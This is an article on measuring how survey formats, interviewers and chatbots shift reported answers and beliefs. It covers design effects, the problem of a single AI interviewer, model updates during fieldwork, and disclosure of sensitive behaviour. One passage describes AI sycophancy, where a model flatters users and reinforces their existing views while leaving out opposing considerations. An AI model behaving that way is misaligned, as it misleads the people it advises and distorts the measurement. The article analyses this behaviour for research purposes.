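# Measuring how conversational AI shifts what people report and believe

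## How a conversation can change a survey answer or a belief

How people answer an opinion question depends partly on who or what asks it. Survey researchers have studied this for decades because it distorts poll results. They call it an interviewer effect when answers vary with the interviewer, and a mode effect when answers vary with the format, such as a face-to-face interview, a telephone call or a web form. Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that generate text in reply to a user) now conduct survey interviews too, and people also ask them for writing help, arguments and advice. Any of these exchanges can shift what a person reports, and some may also shift what the person believes.

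People can give different answers to the same question in different survey formats without changing their minds. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether higher tariffs on imports would be good or bad for the country, with seven options from "very good" to "very bad". A hypothetical respondent mildly favours tariffs, having heard that they protect factory jobs but also raise prices. In a face-to-face interview, she might answer "good" because she guesses that the interviewer approves of tariffs. On a web form, with nobody watching, she might pick "somewhat good". If a chatbot first asks what she thinks and why, she might write a few lines about the cost of her last washing machine, then choose "neither good nor bad" because prices are uppermost in her mind.

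*The Impact of Administration Mode on Response Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment in which Germans were asked whether Japan should limit imports from Germany. They were also asked the reverse, whether Germany should limit imports from Japan. When the question about Japan limiting imports came first, 12.8% of telephone respondents said yes to it, compared with 30.0% of those who filled in a form. When it came second, the telephone figure rose to 30.7%, while the form figure changed less, to 25.0%. The researchers attribute this to a norm of even-handedness: someone who has just considered restricting Japanese goods finds it harder to deny Japan the same right. On the telephone, only the order of the questions could bring that norm to mind, whereas people with a form could read both questions before answering either. The groups were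 small, between 75 and 92 people each, and an American version showed the same pattern but was not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, the order effect should also appear in chatbot interviews, because a chatbot presents one question at a time as a caller does, even though its questions are written.

### The four stages of answering

Survey researchers usually locate the source of such differences by dividing the mental process of answering into four stages: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) developed this scheme for attitude questions in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, and later expanded it with Lance Rips into a book that became the standard reference.

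Comprehension means working out what the question is about. When the subject is unfamiliar, earlier questions can influence this. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before Congress. After a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. Respondents apparently took it for an anti-inflation measure. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the exercise with another unfamiliar issue and a question that explained it, which is good evidence that the earlier questions had changed how respondents interpreted the bill rather than their views on monetary policy.

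Retrieval is the search of memory for relevant beliefs and feelings. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare it to drawing a sample that over-represents the most accessible material. That material may be whatever the person thought about last, which may not be what matters most to her. At the judgment stage she weighs what she has retrieved and combines it into an overall view, perhaps by something like averaging. At the response stage she fits that view to the options on offer, and she may also edit it to agree with what she said earlier or to look good to others (social desirability bias).

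Even when respondents don't edit their answers, they partly construct them. *Survey book of the month, February 2011* (Rosenfeld Media, 2011) reproduces the later book's list of sub-steps, which includes filling in missing details during retrieval and making estimates from partial recall during judgment. A chatbot that offers a detail or summary during these steps can therefore supply something the respondent would otherwise have filled in or estimated alone.

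Tourangeau (2018), looking back after thirty years in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judged the scheme still productive but granted that it neglects motivation and social influence. That gap matters for conversation, and two other approaches help to fill it. The first studies satisficing, the habit of giving an answer that is merely good enough. A tired respondent, for example, may skip most of the retrieval stage. The second approach treats the interview as a conversation with its own rules.

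### An opinion as a sample of considerations

The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman took the idea of sampling further in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They call a reason for favouring one side of an issue a "consideration", and they assume that most people have opposing considerations on most issues. In their model, people answer a question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. Which ones are salient is random, but those recently thought about are more likely to be.

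People's opinions can look unsteady when surveys repeat a question. When American interviewers put the same policy questions to the same people six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. One teacher in a later study argued passionately for more government spending because of a crisis in education, and a month later wanted spending cut because government was too big. Question order can produce equally large swings across a whole sample. In a Cold War experiment, the share of respondents who would admit communist reporters to the United States was 37%, but it was 73% among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

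A person can give different survey answers even when her underlying views are stable. Suppose 80% of a respondent's considerations favour tariffs and 20% oppose them. If she answers from a single consideration drawn at random, she supports tariffs four times out of five, and two separate interviews agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If she draws three and goes with the majority, she supports tariffs about 90% of the time, and two interviews agree with probability 0.81. So people who call more considerations to mind should give steadier answers. A conversation about prices just before the interview makes her more likely to draw considerations against tariffs, so she is less likely to report support that day, even though 80% of her considerations still favour them.

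The theory did less well on a prediction that bears directly on chatbots. Zaller and Feldman expected people who talked through an issue before answering to give more reliable answers, because they would draw on a bigger sample of considerations, but the data did not show this. Among the less politically aware, the correlation between answers given a month apart to a question about government job guarantees was 0.45 with the extra thought and 0.68 without it. The two groups were not fully comparable, because only the group without the extra thought could opt out by declaring no interest, which removed many of its least informed members. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by Tim Wilson and colleagues in which giving reasons made people's stated attitudes worse predictors, possibly because people focused on their reasons and overlooked their feelings. An interviewer that draws out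 a respondent's reasons may therefore get a fuller answer without learning more about the respondent's lasting preferences.

An older school held that people have fixed true attitudes and that surveys measure them with noise. Philip Converse argued that on many issues large parts of the public have no attitude at all. For Zaller and Feldman, most opinions have a centre and a spread, so the word "belief" can still be used for the centre. It is what a person holds true or favours, inferred from answers that agree across time, settings and behaviour. A conversation changes the reported answer when it affects which considerations come to mind as the person responds, and it changes the belief when it adds considerations, removes them, or lastingly alters how much weight the person gives them.

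### Bias, variance and belief in one equation

A simple equation puts these influences side by side:

**reported answer = belief + shared bias of the method + deviation of the particular interviewer + random error**

*Response Effects in Surveys* (Sudman and Bradburn, 1974) uses a formula borrowed from psychological testing, in which the observed response is the true response plus the effects of everything that intervened. Suppose a respondent rates tariffs from 1 ("very bad") to 7 ("very good") and her true belief is 4.8. If face-to-face interviews raise everyone's answer by 0.5, this interviewer's manner adds another 0.3, and a moment's inattention lowers her answer by 0.6, she reports a 5.

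When a researcher averages over a sample, random error shrinks as the number of respondents grows, and the interviewers' deviations cancel as the number of interviewers grows, but the shared bias remains however large the survey is. This is the distinction between bias and variance. Kasprzyk's *Measurement error in household surveys* defines bias as a systematic direction in the gap between answers and true values, and variance as the differences that appear when the same questions are asked more than once. The intra-interviewer correlation, ρ, measures the part of the variance that lies between interviewers. Sudman and Bradburn complained that survey researchers were comfortable treating all error as if it averaged to zero, despite ample evidence that much of it does not.

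A 2021 survey in Jordan shows both a shift in the average answer and variation between interviewers. The Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey, randomly assigned people to a face-to-face or a telephone interview, with different interviewers for each. Yu and Elliott (2024) analysed the answers in *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys*. Of the people interviewed face to face, 40% said that media freedom was guaranteed to a great or medium extent, compared with 59% of those interviewed by telephone. The percentage also varied between interviewers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points face to face and 12 by telephone. Some of that variation arose because interviewers spoke to different kinds of people. After Yu and Elliott adjusted for respondents' characteristics, only one of the twelve items they tested showed a clear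 difference in interviewer variance between the two modes. The evidence for the difference in averages is much stronger.

Yu and Elliott suggest that the more critical face-to-face answers could be the more honest ones, given Jordan's authoritarian government, but no record exists to check them against. Sudman and Bradburn distinguished reports of behaviour, such as a purchase or a vote, which a researcher can in principle verify, from attitudes, which have no outside criterion. Researchers can therefore establish by experiment that two methods of asking for opinions differ by 19 points, but not how much of that difference comes from bias in each method.

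The same difficulty arises after a conversation. If a chat moves the average on the tariff scale by half a point, the shift could come from the method or from a change in belief, and the answers alone wouldn't show which. It could also be a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Tourangeau and Rasinski saw that even question order can change either the answer alone or the belief as well. Most order effects are temporary, but an earlier question sometimes leads a person to apply a norm she hadn't thought was relevant, and then the change may last. If a German respondent still thinks a month later that Japan is entitled to its own import limits, her belief has changed, but if she has gone back to her old answer, only what she reported had changed.

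### Four roles for a chatbot

Chatbots meet people in at least four roles, and each is likely to press on a different part of this scheme.

A chatbot acting as an interviewer asks the questions and writes its own follow-ups. It can clarify a question (comprehension), and its follow-ups bring to mind considerations that a tick-box question would not (retrieval). Who the respondent thinks will read the transcript affects how she edits her answer at the response stage. The chatbot most directly affects the method and interviewer terms of the equation, though an hour spent explaining oneself could conceivably change the belief as well.

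A writing assistant often suggests a sentence before the writer has finished searching her own memory, and accepting it takes less effort than composing another. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a suggestion whatever it says, also makes her more likely to accept it. The suggestion changes her text first, and changes her belief only if she comes to hold the view she accepted. If the suggestions lean the same way for everybody, the whole body of text shares that bias.

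The advocate argues for a position to change the belief itself. It affects retrieval and judgment by supplying new considerations and reasons to weigh old ones differently. Part of any change measured right after the argument may still come from politeness or from salience that fades.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the facts warrant. It probably affects the judgment stage of answering, by giving more weight to the considerations a user has voiced and leaving out opposing ones. The equation treats bias as the same for everyone. Sudman and Bradburn thought that errors probably do depend on the true value, but assumed otherwise to keep the problem manageable. That assumption fails for a sycophantic adviser, which reinforces each user's view instead of pressing its own. Supporters of tariffs would become more supportive and opponents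 more opposed. The average might not move, in which case a study that compared only averages would find no effect.

### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers can report these effects in percentage points for yes-or-no questions, as with the 17-point gap between telephone and form on the German trade question. For graded questions, they can use scale points. Austin and colleagues found that people who discussed immigration with an AI interviewer before answering a seven-point question were on average 0.35 points more favourable to legal status for undocumented immigrants than people who answered without such an interview beforehand. They found no such shift on tariffs. An average shift of 0.35 could mean that about one person in three moved a single step, or that one in seventeen moved from one end of the scale to the other.

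To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread. Sudman and Bradburn used SD units to pool findings from many earlier studies. For a yes-or-no question, the SD is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share saying yes. In the German experiment, 22% of people in the two groups that answered the question first said yes, so the SD is √(0.22 × 0.78), or 0.41, and the gap of 0.17 is about 0.4 SD.

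The same shift equals more standard deviations (SD) when answers vary less. A shift of six percentage points is 0.12 SD when opinion is evenly split, but nearly 0.28 SD when only 5% say yes. On a seven-point scale, a shift of 0.35 points is about 0.18 SD if the answers have an SD of 2 points, and 0.25 SD if they have an SD of 1.4.

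## Differences between interviewers, and what happens when one model does every interview

Interviewers who use the same questionnaire on the same survey can still get different results. In a 1929 article called "Contagious Bias in the Interview", the American sociologist Stuart Rice described a case in which several interviewers had asked homeless men how they became destitute. According to Beullens and Loosveldt's summary in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey* (2016), Rice saw that the interviewers interpreted the men's situation through their own frameworks. One who supported prohibition blamed drink far more often than a socialist colleague, who tended to blame industrial conditions.

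Rice could see the pattern because the interviewers had, more or less by accident, spoken to similar men. In the 1940s the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis arranged this deliberately. He divided a sample at random among several investigators, so that any difference between their results beyond chance had to come from the investigators. Survey researchers call this interpenetrated assignment. Herbert Hyman directed a long programme of experiments on interviewers at the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago and presented the findings in its report *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953). Hyman called the report "a dangerous confession", since readers might reject the whole survey method because of its errors. In 1962 the statistician Leslie Kish put such findings on a common scale, which researchers still use.

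### The design effect

Kish's scale is the intra-interviewer correlation, ρ. Write the answer that respondent i gives to interviewer j as

**yᵢⱼ = μ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ**

Here μ is the average answer across all possible interviewers, bⱼ is the deviation of interviewer j, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to the respondent and the moment. If the deviations have variance σ_b² and the remainder has variance σₑ², then a single answer has variance σ² = σ_b² + σₑ², and

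**ρ = σ_b² / σ²**

At ρ = 0.01, interviewers account for 1% of the variance in answers, and the answers of two people with the same interviewer have a correlation of 0.01.

One per cent sounds negligible, but it matters because each interviewer's deviation enters many answers at once. Suppose J interviewers complete m interviews each, for a total of n = Jm. The respondents' own variation averages out over all n people, while the interviewers' deviations average out only over J interviewers. The variance of the survey's mean is therefore

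**σ_b²/J + σₑ²/n = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

Without interviewer differences, the variance of the mean would be σ²/n. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With ρ = 0.01 and 50 interviews per interviewer, it is 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49. A survey of 2,000 people by 40 such interviewers is as precise as one of about 1,340 people without interviewer differences, and its standard errors are 22% larger than the textbook formula gives.

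Many researchers use the textbook formula anyway. Beullens and Loosveldt searched 221 articles from 2013 that analysed the European Social Survey, a large face-to-face survey in about three dozen countries. Only 13 contained the word "interviewer", and none used it in connection with interviewer effects.

### Detecting differences between interviewers

An estimate of ρ is reliable only if the interviewers had comparable respondents. Randomly assigning respondents to interviewers is fairly easy by telephone, because any interviewer can call any number, but it is expensive face to face. A face-to-face interviewer normally works in one neighbourhood, so differences between her results and a colleague's may come from differences between their neighbourhoods.

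Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, separated the effects of interviewer and area in a German survey on fear of crime. They sampled 160 small areas, listed addresses in each, and divided the addresses at random among several survey organisations. Two of these organisations each sent one interviewer per area. The two interviewers in an area met similar people, so differences between their results suggested an interviewer effect, while similarities suggested an area effect. The fieldwork did not follow the plan exactly. For example, one interviewer refused to return to an area after his hubcaps were stolen there, and his institute had to send someone else.

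Researchers usually analyse such data with a multilevel model. The simplest version is the equation above, with an extra term for the area if needed. The software estimates the variance of each term, and researchers calculate ρ from these estimates by division. If interviewers work in several areas and areas have several interviewers, the model treats the two groupings as crossed.

Random assignment often fails in practice. *The anchoring method*, a 2022 paper, lists some of the reasons: interviewers differ in whom they persuade to take part, those on day shifts reach fewer people with jobs, and managers give the difficult cases to experienced staff. Any of these can produce a ρ that has nothing to do with how the interviewers asked the questions. Researchers usually try to correct for this by adding respondents' age, region and other characteristics to the model, which works only if those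 characteristics capture every relevant difference. Brunton-Smith, Sturgis and Leckie, in *Detecting and understanding interviewer effects on survey data*, accept that this adjustment guarantees nothing but note that it gives patterns similar to those from randomized designs.

The anchoring method relies on questions, called anchors, whose answers an interviewer can hardly influence, such as a respondent's age. Suppose one interviewer's respondents report worse health than average and are also older than average. She cannot have affected their ages, so the age gap must come from which people she interviewed. The method analyses age and reported health together, using the correlation between them to estimate how much of the health gap the age gap explains, and attributes only the rest to the interviewer. The method works only if people report the anchors accurately and the anchors correlate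 with the answer of interest. If one interviewer's respondents really are in worse health but don't differ on any anchor, the method still attributes the difference to the interviewer.

### How large the differences are

The best-known figures come from *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* (Groves and Magilavy, 1986), which analysed nine American telephone surveys. The average ρ in each survey was between 0.002 and 0.02, which means design effects between 1.10 and 1.98 if each interviewer does 50 interviews. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020), a later review, gives a wider range for single questions, from 0.001 to above 0.20, with medians typically below 0.02.

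Face-to-face figures tend to be higher. In the German survey, clustering made standard errors 39% larger on average than in a simple random sample, a design effect of about 1.9, even though interviewers averaged fewer than nine interviews each. By a rough calculation, that requires a ρ of about 0.12 for interviewer and area together. Interviewers accounted for 77% of this clustering on average, which would put their own ρ near 0.09, although neighbourhoods might be expected to matter most for a topic like crime. Brunton-Smith and colleagues cite design effects as high as 5 for some questions in a British household survey. However, the surveys also differed in topic, country and training, which weakens the comparison between modes.

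Researchers disagree about which questions interviewers affect most. Brunton-Smith and colleagues cite Australian and British evidence that answers vary more between interviewers on questions about attitudes than on questions about social background. Groves and Magilavy found little difference between factual and attitude questions, or between open and closed ones. Schnell and Kreuter suggest that interviewers have most influence when the respondent has no ready answer and looks for help, which could reconcile some of these findings. Two of their factual questions fit this explanation well. Interviewers accounted for less than 13% of the clustering in answers about home ownership, which people know, but 67% in answers about the distance to the nearest train station, which most people have to guess.

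Some of what ρ measures may arise outside the questioning itself. *Explaining interviewer effects* (West and Blom, 2017) organises the research by task and describes how interviewers introduce variable error when they find and recruit respondents and when they process data, as well as during the interview. For example, an interviewer who persuades only cheerful people to take part will show a deviation on happiness even if she asks about it neutrally.

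Single estimates of ρ also deserve caution. Groves and Magilavy found them unstable because most of the surveys used only 30 to 40 interviewers, so they averaged across many questions and surveys to get something more reliable. For example, if the true ρ is 0.01 and 35 interviewers complete 50 interviews each, the standard error of the estimated ρ is about 0.007, so a single survey could easily produce an estimate of zero or 0.02. Adding respondents would make each interviewer's average more precise, but the variance between interviewers would still be estimated from a small sample of 35 interviewers.

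### One interviewer for everybody

Suppose a single chatbot conducts all 2,000 interviews. In the formula, J becomes 1 and m becomes n, and the variance of the mean is

**ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n**

Only the right-hand term shrinks as the sample grows, so the variance never falls below ρσ². A simple random sample of 1/ρ people would have that variance, so the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01, the limit is 100 people. A survey of 2,000 people then has an effective sample size of 95, and interviewing ten times as many raises that only to just over 99.

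The table applies the formula to 2,000 respondents. The ρ values 0.002 and 0.02 are the ends of the range for American telephone interviews, and 0.10 is close to the rough figure for face-to-face interviews in Germany. The last column gives √ρ, the standard deviation of one interviewer's deviation, in SD units.

| ρ | Effective sample, 40 interviewers | Effective sample, one interviewer | Ceiling with one interviewer (1/ρ) | Typical shared error |
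|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1,821 | 400 | 500 | 0.04 SD |
| 0.01 | 1,342 | 95 | 100 | 0.10 SD |
| 0.02 | 1,010 | 49 | 50 | 0.14 SD |
| 0.10 | 339 | 10 | 10 | 0.32 SD |

The sampling error of a mean from 2,000 people is about 0.022 SD. At ρ = 0.01, the typical shared error is more than four times as large, which is five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The pollster would publish a margin of error of about ±2 points when it should be ±10.

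All of this is inferred from human interviewers. It assumes that chatbots differ from one another as much as people do, and that the researcher draws one at random from a population with the same ρ. It also describes her uncertainty before she chooses a chatbot. Once she has chosen, the chatbot's deviation is fixed and acts as a bias. *A methodological investigation of non sampling error* (Wiggins, 1990) uses Kish's right-angled triangle, in which one leg is bias, the other is the square root of the variance, and the hypotenuse is total error. When there are many interviewers, their deviations contribute to the variance leg, which hiring more interviewers shortens. If one chatbot does every interview, its deviation is part of the bias leg instead, and repeating the survey with the same chatbot does not reduce it.

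The survey's own data would not reveal the problem. If a chatbot's manner raises every answer by 0.1 SD, the spread of answers stays the same, and so does any standard error calculated from it. Two random halves of the sample would still agree with each other. A multilevel model can't estimate ρ either, because that requires at least two interviewers.

In 1953, Hyman described the same difficulty in other sciences. He argued that survey researchers worried about interviewer error because they worked in teams and kept finding discrepancies between their results, whereas anthropologists mostly worked alone. He warned, "One must not equate ignorance of error with the lack of error." His best example is the Mexican village of Tepoztlán. Robert Redfield had described a contented and well-integrated community, but Oscar Lewis studied it later and found fear, envy and distrust. Redfield's readers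 had no way to suspect this before Lewis's study, and even then they could not be sure who was right, or whether the village had changed.

A single interviewer does have advantages. If the chatbot's deviation is the same for everyone, it cancels when the researcher compares men with women, or this year with last year. Correlations between questions may also be more accurate. Beullens and Loosveldt give an invented example in which two interviewers ask people about their calorie intake and their body mass index. One gets high answers to both questions and the other gets low answers to both, so the pooled data show a much stronger correlation than exists. One interviewer with a constant deviation could not inflate the correlation in this way.

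The deviation need not be constant, though. Brunton-Smith and colleagues built their model on the idea that some interviewers widen the differences between respondents and others narrow them. A chatbot that nudges everyone towards moderate answers would shrink every difference between groups, and again the survey itself would contain no sign of it.

### Do chatbots vary as much as people?

Models may vary less than human interviewers do, because much of the difference between human interviewers comes from small departures from the script. Brunton-Smith and colleagues mention an interviewer who leaves out the same word every time, or who explains an ambiguous phrase when others do not. Software that displays a fixed question cannot drop a word. Consistent with this, Groves and Magilavy found slightly smaller interviewer effects when a computer system guided the telephone interview. For a chatbot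 that only reads out closed questions, ρ between models might be close to zero.

Schnell and Kreuter report that interviewer effects are strongest where interviewers have freedom in phrasing probes, coding answers and deciding when to accept a neutral reply. An AI interviewer that composes its own follow-ups has this kind of freedom. In the first wave of a telephone trial described in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), the AI interviewer sometimes accepted an ambiguous reply and chose the matching answer option itself. It also misheard uncommon words. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists transcription errors and uneven follow-up questions as general weaknesses of AI voice interviewers. If a human interviewer habitually codes "it's all right, I suppose" as "good", this affects only her own 50 respondents, but the same habit affects the whole sample when one AI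 does every interview.

Chatbots also produce their text partly at random, so two respondents who type the same words may get different follow-ups. This randomness is part of the error term e and averages out over respondents, but a model's general tendencies, such as how often it probes or how warmly it reacts, are part of b and do not average out.

There is little direct evidence on how differences between AI interviewers affect what people report. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares several AI interviewing systems, with both human and simulated participants. InterviewGPT was especially prone to repeat a question when the answer was insufficient, while LLMRoleplay covered the most of the interview guide and drew the largest volume of relevant answers. The systems clearly behave differently, but these measures do not show whether people would report different opinions as a result.

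Most studies of AI interviews have used very few models. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) lists five earlier studies, three of which used only models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The other two used three models each. Three models are enough to detect a large difference but far too few to estimate ρ. If the true value of ρ is 0.01 and 2,000 people are divided among three models, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.011, which is larger than ρ. Having ten or twenty times as many respondents would barely reduce that error.

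The experiment by Guven and colleagues has a related weakness, because it compared only two human interviewers with one small model given one set of instructions. The 41 students were randomly assigned to chat with the AI interviewer or a person, and the AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions and drew about 65% more text. Random assignment makes it credible that this model drew more text than these two people, but three interviewers are too few to show whether AI interviewers in general draw more text than people do.

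The assumption that chatbots vary as people do is therefore untested. A proper test would randomly assign respondents to twenty or more models and ask everyone the same closed questions. Even a ρ much smaller than the one for human interviewers would matter, because a single interviewer's shared error shrinks only with the square root of ρ. At ρ = 0.001, a tenth of the value used above, the shared error would be 0.03 SD, still more than the sampling error of a 2,000-person survey.

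### Randomizing across models and prompts

The natural remedy is interpenetrated assignment, which gives each interviewer a random share of the respondents. This requires expensive travel in a face-to-face survey but only a few lines of code in an online one. With K models as interviewers instead of one, the typical shared error falls from √ρ to √(ρ/K), and the ceiling on the effective sample rises from 1/ρ to K/ρ. At ρ = 0.01, ten models reduce the shared error to 0.03 SD, and 2,000 respondents give an effective sample of about 670 instead of 95. The researcher can also compare the models' results, which at least shows when one model's results are far from the others'.

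The prompt, meaning the instructions that a researcher gives the model, should be treated the same way. A model instructed to be "warm and encouraging" may get different answers from one instructed to be "neutral and brief". If a researcher crosses four models with five prompts, the twenty combinations reduce shared error less than twenty separate interviewers would, because combinations that use the same model share that model's effect on answers. Suppose that models account for 0.6% of the variance in answers, prompts for 0.3%, and particular combinations for 0.1%. The typical shared error is then √(0.006/4 + 0.003/5 + 0.001/20), or about 0.046 SD, which is about twice what twenty unrelated interviewers would give. In this case, adding a fifth model would reduce the error more than adding a sixth prompt.

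Simulated respondents offer a cheap way to screen many combinations before fieldwork, and *InterviewPlayground* was built for this. In its comparisons, LLMRoleplay scored highest on coverage and relevant volume with both simulated and human participants. But simulated participants said when a question made them uncomfortable, which led the interviewer to move on, while human participants often kept quiet during the interview and complained in the survey afterwards. A model that presses too hard on sensitive topics could therefore look more tactful in simulation than it would be with real people.

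A more serious limit of randomizing across models is that it removes only the deviations on which models differ. Developers train their models on overlapping text and tune them in similar ways, for instance to be polite and to steer away from certain sensitive subjects. If all models are a little too encouraging, they push all respondents' answers in the same direction. Suppose half of the variance at ρ = 0.01 comes from a deviation that every model shares. With ten models, the actual shared error is 0.074 SD, only about a quarter less than the 0.1 SD of a single model. But the researcher sees only the differences between models, from which she would calculate an error of 0.022 SD, so she would be too confident in her results.

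Human interviewers have this problem too. Beullens and Loosveldt note that interviewers from one area may share training, supervisors, local beliefs and even an accent. Olson and colleagues add that fixed interviewer traits, such as sex or race, can bias results even when ρ is small, because a staff mostly from one group pushes answers in one direction.

To find a bias that all chatbots share, a researcher needs a comparison group without a chatbot. Schnell and Kreuter had a similar comparison because they also ran a postal survey in the same 160 areas, with no interviewer to affect the answers. Researchers running an AI survey can likewise assign some respondents at random to a plain web form and, if the budget allows, others to human interviewers. The difference between the groups is then a mode effect, which includes any bias the models share. It doesn't show which group's answers are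 closer to the truth, and a web form has its own biases. On a smaller scale, NORC's *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews* recommends randomizing where an AI interviewer probes, so that researchers can estimate how probing affects the answers they care about.

### When the model changes during fieldwork

An AI interviewer may change partway through a survey without the researcher knowing, so that some respondents have a different interviewer from the rest. Most AI interviewers run on a company's servers, and Guven and colleagues warn that companies update such models without announcement, may add hidden instructions, and can withdraw a model at any time.

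Human interviewers change as well. Wiggins found that individual interviewers' deviations did not always persist from one survey wave to the next, and cites evidence that performance begins to slip soon after training. But forty interviewers drift in different directions at different times, so much of the drift cancels, whereas an update to a single model changes every interview from that day on.

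A model update halfway through fieldwork does no extra harm to the overall average. It even helps slightly if the old and new versions deviate independently, because the survey then averages over two interviewers. But an update can distort trends. At ρ = 0.01, two independent versions typically differ by √(2ρ), or 0.14 SD, which is seven percentage points on an evenly divided question. The sampling error of a change between two waves of 1,000 people is just over two points, so a tracking poll could report a swing in public opinion that came entirely from a model update. Successive versions of one model are probably more alike than two independent versions, so seven points is more likely an upper figure than a typical one.

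Researchers may also change the interviewer themselves, with good reason. Between the two waves of *AI Telephone Surveying*, they programmed the AI interviewer to prompt people who had fallen silent, because in the first wave each side had sometimes waited for the other to speak. Guven and colleagues discarded all four AI interviews from their first day, after the system repeated questions and once produced long, unrelated passages, and they revised it before continuing. They lost little data by discarding only four interviews. Researchers who had already completed 1,000 would be under more pressure to keep them and compare them with interviews done after the change.

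People who answer on the first day may differ from those who need three reminders, so a change in answers after a model update may not come entirely from the update. If the later respondents are also younger, for example, age may explain part of the shift. The anchoring method addresses the same problem and could help here, but it is simpler to keep the model from changing during the study. Guven and colleagues ran a small open model, OpenHermes 2.5, on their own machines, where nobody else could alter it, and other researchers can run the identical version. Researchers who need a company's larger model can request a dated version, if the company offers one, and record which version conducted each interview. If a change is unavoidable, they can run the old and new versions side by side for a while and assign respondents to them at random to estimate the difference directly.

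## Who seems to be asking: candour, social pressure and identity

People sometimes edit an answer at the response stage to look good to whoever is listening. For example, a woman who remembers using marijuana may tell an interviewer that she has never used it.

A respondent may be thinking about people other than the interviewer. Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, count a question as sensitive if people fear disapproval for a truthful answer, fear other consequences such as prosecution, or feel that the matter is nobody else's business. A web form removes the interviewer, but a parent can still look over the respondent's shoulder, and the researchers still hold the data. A chatbot also removes the interviewer, but somebody may still read the transcripts.

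### Sensitive behaviour

Tourangeau and Smith tested how much the interviewer affects answers in a study of 339 adults in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. They randomly assigned households to one of three versions of the same questionnaire. In the first, an interviewer read the questions from a laptop and typed in the answers. In the second, respondents read the questions and typed the answers themselves, while the interviewer did paperwork without looking at the screen. The third was like the second, except that a recorded voice also read each question through headphones.

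| Behaviour reported | Interviewer asks | Respondent reads the screen | Screen and recorded voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana, ever | 44.8% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| Cocaine, ever | 11.3% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Oral sex, past five years | 51.5% | 64.6% | 75.3% |
| Anal sex, past five years | 4.8% | 9.8% | 20.2% |

The largest gap for marijuana is 21.5 percentage points, or about 0.43 SD. With roughly 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size. The differences between the cocaine figures could be due to chance.

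Oddly, the version with a human voice drew the most admissions. Tourangeau and Smith suggest that hearing the questions made them easier to follow, while the headphones kept them private. The result could also reflect differences between interviewers, because the audio version needed faster laptops, which went to eight interviewers who at first did only audio interviews.

The questions about sexual partners are more revealing, because men and women have reason to misreport in opposite directions. In a closed population, men and women must have the same total number of opposite-sex partners, yet the men in this study reported an average of 8.4 lifetime partners and the women 4.8. The gap was widest when an interviewer asked. Women reported 1.66 times as many lifetime partners when they used the laptop with the recorded voice as when an interviewer asked, while the number men reported barely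 changed. For the past year, men reported 25% fewer partners with the recorded voice than to an interviewer, and 46% fewer when they only read the questions on the screen.

This is the pattern we would expect if men exaggerate to an interviewer and women leave partners out. But it was not statistically significant on its own, and became clear only among people who had first answered questions with a disapproving slant, such as whether "casual sexual relations are unwise and often dangerous". Those questions presumably made respondents think harder about how they would look.

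These comparisons remove the interviewer and add a computer at the same time. Tourangeau and Smith describe an experiment by Jared Jobe and colleagues that separated the two changes, with 1,000 women in Chicago. Some women answered to an interviewer and others answered alone, and both groups included computer and paper versions. The computer made little difference, but answering alone clearly increased the reporting of sexual behaviour.

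A much larger body of evidence suggests that people admit slightly more on a computer than on paper. In *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, Gnambs and Kaspar (2014) pooled 460 comparisons covering 125,672 people, who each completed a questionnaire alone, either on paper or on a computer. The pooled ratio of the share admitting a behaviour on a computer to the share admitting it on paper was 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.11 to 1.28. If 20% of people admit something on paper, about 24% would admit it on a computer.

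The ratio was higher for sexual behaviour (1.29) than for drugs, tobacco and alcohol (1.17), and it rose with the sensitivity of the question. For delinquency and for being a victim of abuse, it was not statistically distinguishable from 1. Recorded voices brought no general advantage, which is a reason not to give much weight to the headphones in Cook County. The samples were young, with a median age of 19, and the analysis covered only anonymous surveys, because earlier research had found an advantage for computers only in those. An AI interviewer that knows the respondent's name or telephone number may not have that advantage.

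No one in this analysis was questioned by an interviewer, so the ratio of 1.19 does not estimate the effect of replacing a person with a machine. For that comparison, Gnambs and Kaspar cite an earlier review by Tourangeau and Ting Yan. In the median of its seven studies, people reported illicit drug use about 1.3 times as often when they answered by themselves as when an interviewer asked.

### What a record check adds

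Researchers usually read higher reports of embarrassing behaviour as more honest reports. The numbers alone don't establish this. Suppose a share p of people have used a drug, a fraction d of them deny it, and nobody claims it falsely. The survey then finds

**reported share = p × (1 − d)**

and the ratio between a form and an interviewer is

**(1 − d_form) / (1 − d_interviewer)**

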